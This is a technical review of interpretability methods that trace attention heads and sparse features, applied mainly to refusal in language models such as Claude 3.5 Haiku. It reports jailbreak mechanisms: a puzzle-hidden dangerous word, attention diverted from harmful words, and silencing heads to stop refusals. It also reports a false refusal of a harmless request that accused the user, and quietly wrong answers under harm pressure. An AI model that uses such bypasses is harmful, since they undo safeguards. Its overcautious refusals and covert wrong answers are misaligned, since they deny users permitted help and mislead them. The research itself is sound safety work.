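Heads 1 and 2 are equally important by weights, but on this prompt head 1 supplies 80% of the total and head 2 only 30%, while head 3 slightly reduces it. Adding up the columns instead of the rows shows that the signal comes entirely from "bomb". The encoder then adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero. With a constant of −1, the feature's activation would be 4.0, and with −6 the feature would be inactive.

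The weight-based share is only a proxy, because a long slice doesn't prove that the head causes the feature to activate. Kissane and colleagues tested it on induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In the two-layer model, 450 of the 586 features with a share of at least 0.6 for a known induction head behaved like induction features on real text, compared with 3 of 500 features with a share below 0.1. For one of the induction features, which predicts "board", the same head explained 94% of the variance in direct feature attribution, so the two methods agreed on a head whose role was already known.

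### Following features back through the model

Direct feature attribution shows that a feature came from "bomb", but not what the model had already computed at that token. Kissane and colleagues answer this by repeating the calculation backwards through the layers:

1. They choose an active feature and find the source token that contributes most.
2. They use a second SAE to split the residual stream at that token into features, and calculate how much each one contributes through the value vectors.
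3. They choose one of these features and find which earlier attention and MLP layers wrote it.
4. They split the output of an earlier attention layer into its own features, choose one, and return to the first step.

This works because they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. Each head's output is then a linear function of its input, so the contributions add up.

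Their example is the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The trace starts from a layer-10 feature at the last token and leads back to "is", then to a layer-2 feature for tokens that follow "Dave". Information about Dave therefore seems to travel through the word "is". But at "is", the reconstruction error contributed 0.13, almost twice as much as the largest single feature. The biggest source of the residual feature they followed was an MLP layer, which the method can't trace through because MLPs are nonlinear. The trace is one readable path among several, and not necessarily the most important.

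Freezing also leaves the attention pattern unexplained. In the toy example, the trace uses head 1's weight of 0.8 on "bomb" without showing where that weight comes from. This is a serious gap for jailbreaks, since the attack text in the experiments on refusal heads drew attention away from the harmful request. A frozen trace would show the harmful words contributing less but not why. Explaining that requires QK attribution, which splits the attention score itself into features. Frozen contributions can also mispredict the effect of removing a feature, because later heads in the real model might then attend elsewhere.

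### A new finding in a well-known circuit

The name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 Small was a good test because researchers had already studied its heads closely. They knew that the circuit depends on a signal about the position of the repeated name ("John" in the Mary and John example), but they didn't know what it contained.

Kissane and colleagues split the layer-5 attention output at the second "John" into features and removed them one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three, when removed, lowered the model's preference for the right name by more than 0.2 on average. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier come just before or just after "and", which suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its absolute position or its distance from the repetition.

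They then tested the idea without the SAE, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference, relative to setting the outputs to zero. When only "and" was changed to "alongside", it kept just 43%. Together, the two results are strong evidence for the idea because they rule out the obvious alternatives. The signal may be a little broader than the word "and", though, since "plus" preserved 68%.

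Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also found features related to "and" in this task. They compared prompts beginning "When Mary and John" with prompts beginning "When John and Mary". The same heads were involved in both, but the features were completely different, so a circuit drawn with whole heads would show one mechanism where there seem to be two.

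Kissane and colleagues also used features to distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. The features tied to head 1 mostly became active only when at least two tokens repeated. When the researchers altered real examples so that only one token repeated, head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43. Refusal heads with similar scores could also differ, for example by responding to different kinds of harm.

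These SAEs weren't good enough to explain the whole circuit. On the name task, the reconstructions worked well in layers 1 to 6 but poorly in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards, where the heads that finally copy the name are.

### Building a circuit from features

Tracing one feature at a time is slow. Marks, Rager and colleagues automated the search in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using Pythia-70M, a small research model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer and treated every feature at every token as a possible node in the circuit.

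Their method needs a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For refusal, this could be the difference between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". It also needs pairs of prompts. The effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when they patch its activation from the second prompt into the first. They estimate this with attribution patching, which uses the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}})$$

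If $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the activation falls from 4 on the first prompt to 1 on the second, the estimated effect is −1.5. But if $m$ stops rising once the activation passes 2, the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero, although the real effect is −0.5. Marks and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values. They keep the features with the largest effects, estimate the effects of the connections between them in a similar way, and draw the connections whose effects exceed a second threshold.

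They also give the SAE's reconstruction error its own node in each place. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and leaving them out would attribute the whole behaviour to the features the SAE found. An error node with a large effect shows where the explanation is incomplete.

To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculate how much of the full model's performance survives:

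$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. On subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes gave most of the performance, while half the performance took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes this contrast between features and neurons.

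Small circuits are easier to read but explain less. Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past a clause to the verb. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the performance depends on parts of the model outside it.

The result also depends on which SAE is used. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares graphs from SAEs trained with different random seeds. When each feature could correspond to only one feature in the other SAE, a graph carried over between them reproduced about 25% of the squared size of its connections. Allowing combinations of up to 32 features raised this to 57%. Researchers should therefore check a refusal circuit built with one SAE against another before treating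 its individual features as parts of the model.

### Exact links through transcoders

Ge and colleagues avoid the gradient approximation by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder. This is a network much like an SAE, except that it reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. Its features are sparse, and the connection between two of them has a fixed strength. If an earlier feature has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a later feature has encoder vector $e_j$, the direct contribution is:

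$$f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 1.5, an activation of 2 contributes 3, and an activation of 4 on another prompt contributes 6. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also splits each contribution into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. A gradient through the original MLP, by contrast, describes the MLP's behaviour only near one set of activations.

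A connection can also pass through an attention head, in which case its strength also depends on the head's OV matrix and attention weight. Ge and colleagues hold the attention weight fixed. For a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets, they found that the main input was a feature for the opening bracket, and one layer-1 head carried 83.8% of that input's contribution on average. The same calculation could measure how much of a harmful word's contribution to a refusal feature passes through a particular safety head.

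To find a circuit, Ge and colleagues work backwards from the output and drop weak nodes along the way, so that no node's contribution includes paths through discarded nodes. The contributions of the remaining starting nodes add up exactly to the output of the reduced graph. The researchers can therefore evaluate a circuit without removing anything from the model, which avoids triggering backup heads that would compensate for the removed parts. But this tests the graph's arithmetic, not the model's behaviour. The links are exact only in the replacement model, so if a transcoder approximates its MLP badly, the graph can still be wrong about the original model.

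Ge and colleagues discarded the reconstruction errors because nobody could interpret them, but newer graphs usually include them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), each transcoder has an error term that makes the replacement model behave identically to the original on the given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, and calls the resulting diagrams attribution graphs.

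Such graphs normally explain the score of one output token, which is awkward for refusal because a model can refuse in many ways. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to explain the projection of the residual stream onto a chosen direction. Applied to the refusal direction, this method could show which features produce that projection on a given prompt, a question Arditi and colleagues left open in 2024.

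### One code per head

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use an SAE to pick out heads rather than to explain them. They take five examples of a task and five altered versions with no correct answer, average each head's output over the tokens, and train a small SAE on the results. For each head and example they keep only the number of the most active feature, which they call a code. A head's score is the share of its codes that appear only in the real examples:

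$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|}$$

$P_h$ is the set of codes the head produces on the real examples, and $N_h$ is the set it produces on the altered ones. If a head produces codes 3, 7 and 9 on the real examples and codes 3 and 5 on the altered ones, two of its four distinct codes appear only on the real examples, so it scores 0.5. A second version uses pairs of codes that occur together in two heads on the real examples but not on the altered ones.

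On three well-studied circuits, this method identified the right heads at least as well as established methods in nearly every comparison. The whole process usually took under 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. It is fast because O'Neill and Bui make no interventions, whereas the established methods test components by removing or replacing them. But without interventions, a high score shows only a correlation. Two heads with matching codes may both be responding to the same earlier signal without either reading from the other.

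Keeping one code also discards everything else a head is doing, so a weak refusal signal could be lost if the head also carries a stronger one. The choice of examples would matter even more for refusal than for grammar. If one set contains "bomb" and the other contains "lamp", any head that carries the name of the object could get unique codes, whether or not it affects refusal. I would use the method to find candidate heads quickly, then follow up with patching.

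### Attention dictionaries for current models

Researchers no longer have to train their own SAEs for every model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, mostly for the base versions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) followed with *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their attention SAEs use the joint vector of head outputs, so both ways of tracing a feature to heads work, and every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features.

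For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base model's SAEs on the chat model's replies to user prompts. The prompts come from general conversation datasets, where harmful requests are presumably a minority, so the SAEs may still lack a clear feature for rare kinds of refusal.

Coverage of other model families is less even. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) cover seven Qwen models, six of them base models, but only their residual streams. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes attention outputs for Qwen3 models. Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B, also covers attention, but its SAEs take the output after the heads have been summed. Direct feature attribution still works, because the sum can be split back into heads on any prompt, but weight-based shares can't be calculated because the dictionary directions are not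 divided by head.

How well these SAEs reconstruct attention depends on the measure. In Gemma 3, attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs left roughly the same amount of variance unexplained, but inserting the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions most for the residual stream. This is expected, because replacing the stream replaces everything computed so far, while replacing an attention output changes only one term in a sum. In Qwen3-4B, however, attention SAEs explained much of the variance but harmed predictions more than the other two kinds. An SAE can therefore score well on variance and still lose information the model uses. For work on refusal, the most relevant check is whether the model still refuses the same prompts when the reconstruction replaces the original output.

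Attention SAEs have also wasted much of their capacity on dead features, which never become active. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) link this to the low dimensionality of attention outputs, which effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A typical SAE starts with feature directions spread over all available dimensions. When they instead started the directions within the dimensions that attention uses, and also changed the optimiser, dead features fell from 87% to under 1% in a million-feature SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. They found a strong correlation between unused dimensions and dead features but say the causal mechanism is still unresolved.

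A newer approach, from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the attention layer with a large set of very simple heads trained to imitate it, only a few of which are active at each token. Each simple head writes along a single direction, like an SAE feature, but also has its own attention pattern, which shows where its information came from. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these heads with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs can show attention as labelled nodes, whereas graphs built only from transcoders show it as links between MLP features.

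## Explaining where a head looks

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", so some head attended to the name and copied it. This explains little unless we also know why the head attended to that token rather than another. The graph can't show why it did, because *Circuit Tracing* freezes the attention patterns.

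Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with two calculations in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. QK attribution splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and head loadings show which heads carry each connection in the graph.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to a pair of tokens depends on the residual stream at the query token, $x_q$, and at the key token, $x_k$:

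$$s = x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

Each vector splits into SAE features as before, with constant $b$, directions $d_i$ and error $\varepsilon$. If $a_i$ are the activations at the query token and $a'_j$ those at the key token, multiplying out gives:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\; d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^T W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^T W_{QK}\, d_j + b^T W_{QK}\, b + (\text{terms with } \varepsilon)$$

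The first sum has one term for each pair of features. The third sum pairs the query-side constant with key-side features, so it measures the head's tendency to attend to certain features whatever the query token contains. The formula breaks down the score that determines the attention weight, which direct feature attribution takes as given. Ge and colleagues split attention scores this way in 2024, and Kamath and colleagues later made the method part of attribution graphs.

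Suppose a head's queries and keys have two dimensions, and the constants and errors are zero. At the last token of a prompt, a "start of a reply" feature has activation 2 and a "fiction" feature has activation 1. The query matrix maps their directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1). At "bomb", a "weapon" feature has activation 3 and a "noun" feature has activation 2. The key matrix maps their directions to (1, −1) and (0.5, 0).

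| Query-side feature | With "weapon" | With "noun" |
|---|---|---|
| "Start of a reply" | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| "Fiction" | 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3 | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 |

The four terms add up to 5, which is also the dot product of the full query vector (2, 1) and key vector (4, −3). The dot product alone doesn't show that one pair lowers the score. If someone recast the request as a scene in a novel and the "fiction" activation rose to 3, its term with "weapon" would become −9. The score for "bomb" would then fall to −1, even though nothing at that token had changed.

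Some evidence suggests that these pair terms predict what a feature does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed them from the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models and picked features that should strongly steer attention in the next layer. Removing one of these features changed attention far more than removing a comparison feature active at the same token. The median ratio of the two changes was between 43 and 2,161 for query-side features and between 9 and 37 for key-side features, depending on the model and layer. But they tested each selected feature on the prompt where it was most active, which probably inflates the ratios.

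### Which head carries a connection

QK attribution explains the score of one head, so a researcher first has to know which head to examine. Take a source feature at position $p_s$ and a target feature one layer later at position $p_t$, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $v_s$ and $v_t$. If $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$, its loading on the connection is:

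$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^T O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction. The last factor is how much the head attends from the target's position to the source's position on this prompt. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a bracket of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 then has a loading of 2.4, while a head with a bracket of 1.0 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.6. If these are the only two heads, the first carries 80% of what attention contributes to the connection, so its score is the one to split.

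In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the heads were the most informative part of the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" feed into features that mark the statement as plausible or discordant, but different heads carry the connection. The banana features also differed a little between the prompts, though not in a way that explained the opposite results.

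QK attribution then showed that pairing banana features with yellow features raised attention scores in one set of heads and lowered them in the other, while pairing them with red features had the opposite effect. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The heads themselves seem to compare the colour with the fruit, which a graph that adds all heads together would not show.

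### Why every layer needs features

In a graph built from transcoders, two connected features can be many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can pass through any of the heads or skip them all. With ten layers of 32 heads, that makes $33^{10}$ possible paths, or about 1.5 quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each connection passes through at most one head in sequence. Several heads in the same layer may contribute to a connection, but calculating 32 loadings is easy. Longer routes appear in the graph as chains of features.

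They tried three ways of placing the features. The first uses multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues developed in *Progress on Attention* to replace attention layers. Each feature's encoder reads from the source token, its fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries it to other positions, and its decoder writes at the destination. The second adds SAEs on attention outputs to a graph of ordinary transcoders. The third uses an SAE on the residual stream at each layer.

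Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs because reconstruction errors accumulate across layers in the other two methods until error nodes dominate the graph. With residual-stream SAEs, however, connections through MLP layers are no longer linear. The researchers calculate these connections with gradients, so a connection they find may hold only for the prompt they are studying.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that several heads often carry a feature together, so a refusal signal may not belong to any single head. These transcoders reuse the model's original attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does,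 and neither can SAEs on attention outputs. The team also tried to learn matching query and key features directly from the attention patterns. In the simplest version, about a thousand features for repeated text contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, which was still poor.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* handles the large number of paths differently. It holds one head constant in the gradient calculation and measures how much of a connection disappears, which gives the total for all paths through that head. A path through two heads counts towards both, so the shares can overlap. Analysing a graph took several hours for ordinary GPT-2 and several minutes for a version trained to use few attention connections. In the version with few connections, on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs accounted for 90% of each connection.

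### How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks an answer

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model in what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph connected the letter "B" in the prompt with the answer "B", but it didn't show how the model selected that letter. Using head loadings, they found a fairly small group of heads of a kind that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls answer selection heads.

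On the key side, "correct answer" features are active at the right option. They raise the heads' attention scores when paired with query-side features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. In one such head, this interaction was strongly positive compared with 1,000 random pairs. The "correct answer" features also raise the scores when paired with the query-side constant, so the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. The OV circuit then copies the option's letter forward. Under normal conditions, the model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in Anthropic's test set, but a stated harmful purpose can disrupt the selection.

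To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" features in the keys. They weakened these features at option B, and in two further versions they also added them at option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which is good evidence that the features help determine the choice. Because they changed only the keys, the effect should come from where the heads attend. The test doesn't show how the model works out that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that features for the year combine with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide most of the inputs from other tokens.

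A blog post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, disputes that such features are the main mechanism. Its experiments put the options before the question. Earlier tokens receive no information from later ones, so a model generally can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. Yet in three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types, accuracy was at least 90% whether the options or the question came first, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders.

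This is a serious objection to treating correct-answer features as a general explanation, but it doesn't contradict the steering result in Claude. The post compares lists of heads but doesn't examine the features they read. The same head could respond to a "correct answer" feature in one order and match the question with the content of an option in the other order. The post acknowledges that two mechanisms might share heads.

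### The same heads in ordinary text

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this explanation more plausible. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool that shows a head's attention patterns across a large body of text and calculates QK attributions for a chosen pair of tokens. They examined an answer selection head and found that none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped classify sentiment and continue a dialogue between two speakers.

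Each task used different features, but in each one the key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce that kind of content. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly perpendicular to other features that mark relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one broad function, but they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text.

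The name "answer selection head" is therefore too narrow, and "safety head" could be too. A head that researchers find using harmful requests may have a more general function that the model also uses when handling those requests.

Another head in the study had three unrelated functions. It linked the two parts of a year such as 1776, linked the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one. The QK attributions for individual years fit a rule covering 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A rule that correctly explains several examples may therefore still be wrong.

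Feature pairs are most useful when the attended token looks meaningless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair matched a query-side feature for Ivory Coast with a key-side feature for Zambia. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits other evidence that the head responds to places that don't belong together. Refusal heads may work similarly when they attend to a bracket after the user's request, since earlier heads could have stored information there about whether the request is harmful.

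### Competition, position and backup heads

How much attention a token gets depends on its score relative to the scores of other tokens. Suppose "bomb" has a score of 5 and the only other token has a score of 3. The softmax gives "bomb" a weight of 0.88. If a jailbreak adds a token with a score of 7, the weight of "bomb" falls to 0.12, even though its score and feature pairs are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to search them by hand to find which other tokens matter.

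Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, searched for such competitors automatically in GPT-2 Small. One attention feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched this kind of two-token pattern also contained a competing feature. In the first layer, the feature's activation fell further as the researchers added more copies of a competing token. Their search is a partial solution because it considered only the strongest pair for each feature. The difference between two tokens' scores can also be split into feature pairs in the same way, because the score is linear in the key.

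Many current models also complicate the analysis by using rotary embeddings, which change the query and key calculations according to where the tokens are. The score for any two positions still splits into terms for pairs of features, but the size of each term depends on the distance between the tokens. Kamath and colleagues left this effect for future work. For example, if a prompt mentions several aunts, their analysis doesn't explain how the model chooses the most recent one.

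In steering tests, other heads may also compensate for the ones being changed. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name respond to a feature at "Sally" for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers had to remove this feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads before the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

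In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% to 10% would be about 30 to 100 heads. Huang and colleagues silenced 50 heads, which is within that range, to stop Llama-3-8B from refusing.

### Finding query and key directions by contrast

All these feature pairs depend on a learned dictionary, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) lists instability among the known drawbacks of such dictionaries. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one. They choose a property, such as the category of a word, and collect a head's query vectors $q$ and key vectors $k$. They average the products $qk^T$ over pairs that match in this property and over pairs that don't, then subtract:

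$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[qk^T \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[qk^T \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose every query is $(z, 1)$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A matching key is also $(z, 1)$, and a non-matching key is $(-z, 1)$. The averages and their difference are:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

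The second coordinate is the same in both conditions, so it cancels. The remainder shows that the head compares the property along the first coordinate. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the relevant query and key directions and shows how many there are.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' components in these directions moved attention from one category to another, though not all of it.

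In a second task, the prompt places objects in labelled boxes and asks which box holds the jam. The heads use both the object's place in the order, which takes two or three directions, and its identity, which takes nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers also split each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. If the first two parts overlap, the shared portion counts towards whichever one they calculate first.

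For refusal, researchers could compare keys at harmful words with keys at harmless words in otherwise identical prompts. This would test whether a head responds to harm, but researchers must choose the property to look for in advance, so the method would be unlikely to reveal a pair as unexpected as Ivory Coast and Zambia.

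## Refusals and withheld answers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete published example of tracing both attention heads and features in one safety behaviour comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic first used attribution graphs to find the features that lead the model to refuse. They later used QK attribution to show how one refusal feature changes where certain heads attend, which often leads the model to give a wrong answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose.

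### From a specific harm to a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They traced each refusal back from the word "I", because fine-tuning taught Claude to begin refusals with phrases such as "I apologize". This first word is a convenient proxy for the decision to refuse, but tracing from it shows little about how the refusal continues.

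When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the graph contains these steps:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons.
2. These features combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb.
3. The bomb-making features activate features for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the weapon-request features activate a group for harmful requests and refusals.
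5. This group raises the score of "I".

Claude also refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, although it will write one for either product alone. Neither word is alarming on its own, so the refusal depends on knowing that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. After suppressing groups of features on this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction found in earlier research may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. They also say that Claude may have stronger safety training than the models in that research, so an intervention has to act at an earlier step to prevent a refusal.

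To test whether the same features recur, the researchers made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a cone of directions describes refusal better than a single direction.

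The transcoder's weights also give an estimate of how features connect across all prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, are active mostly in text like that used for pretraining. They feed into more general features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them. In support, they note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. I find this evidence weak, because a dictionary can hardly learn refusal features from text with few refusals, whatever the model has learned.

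The harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply. Similarly, the 2023 patching experiment on Llama-2 found that a bracket just after the request carried a signal that could make the model refuse. Both models seem to store a judgement about the request at a token with no meaning of its own, where later heads can read it.

Refusals over missing knowledge happen unless something prevents them, whereas refusals over harm need something in the request to trigger them. If a user asks which sport an unknown person plays, Claude declines because a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with the assistant. Features for famous people and known answers normally switch this group off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the unknown name, the model named a sport, apparently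 at random. However, the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that these features are only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. When they suppress a feature to check a graph, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at preset values, which guarantees that some of the effects inside the model agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's reply as the most important test.

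### What the graphs left out

These graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, and a partly successful jailbreak showed how much that matters for refusal. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence.

According to the graph, the model assembled the word from separate pieces and didn't represent the word's meaning until after writing it out. Even then, the two most plausible harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak activity on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the attention heads had failed to connect the word with the instruction to make something. When they tested this by artificially activating a bomb-making feature at that word, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features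 raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. This supports the idea that the model needs to combine the object with the action before it refuses.

The model's eventual refusal also depended on attention. In the graph, new-sentence features combine with harmful-request features to produce the word "However", which opens the refusal. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept the attention patterns frozen, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they zeroed the same features but let the attention patterns change, the model kept complying. The graph had therefore missed the most important effect of the new-sentence features, which was to change where heads attend.

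Anthropic's April 2025 update describes a related prompt that spelt "bomb" in separate letters. Claude refused it, and the graph at first looked like the one for the direct request, but it contained no features specific to making a bomb. To test whether the verb "make" was driving the refusal, the researchers replaced it with "detect". The request was now harmless, but the model still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It answered the same question helpfully when the user wrote "bomb" normally.

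The graph led the researchers to discover that the disguised prompt strengthened refusal, which they had expected it to weaken. The graph didn't show why, because tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from safety training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

The graph explained the false accusation. Once the model had started a refusal, the sentence called for a bad action, and "creating" fits well with "bomb". When the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through the sentence, the model wrote "bomb detection" instead, which matched the request. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore result from the refusal rather than cause it.

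The same update shows that feature labels can be misleading. One feature appeared, from its public examples, to concern making bombs. But it activated more strongly on a question about "bomb" as slang (113.5% of its activation on the strongest public example) than on a request to make a bomb (89.3%). The public examples came from too narrow a set of texts. This is a particular risk in refusal research, where a feature for a dangerous word can easily be mistaken for a feature for a dangerous request.

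### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a behaviour that the earlier graphs were poorly suited to explain. If a user states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.5 Haiku often gives the wrong answer instead of refusing. For example, a user might say they plan to hurt a neighbour's dog and then ask whether (A) rice or (B) chocolate is poisonous to dogs. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

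The behaviour is easy to measure because the reply is a single letter. This format may also help explain why the model doesn't decline, since an instruction to answer with one letter weakens refusal in open models too.

The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The statements cut Claude's accuracy from 100% to 48.1% (62 of 129 correct).

Random guessing would give about 50%, so this total has several possible explanations. The model might lose track of the right answer and in effect guess, or it might withhold the answer on half the questions and respond normally to the rest. It doesn't pick the wrong option every time, because its accuracy would then be close to zero.

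### Does the model still represent the right answer?

The researchers tested whether the stated purpose changes which option the model represents as correct. They took the "correct answer" feature that Kamath and colleagues had found in the same model and summed its activity over each option's tokens. Under harm pressure, the total for the right option was lower than usual, but it was still higher than the total for the wrong option in 93% of the questions.

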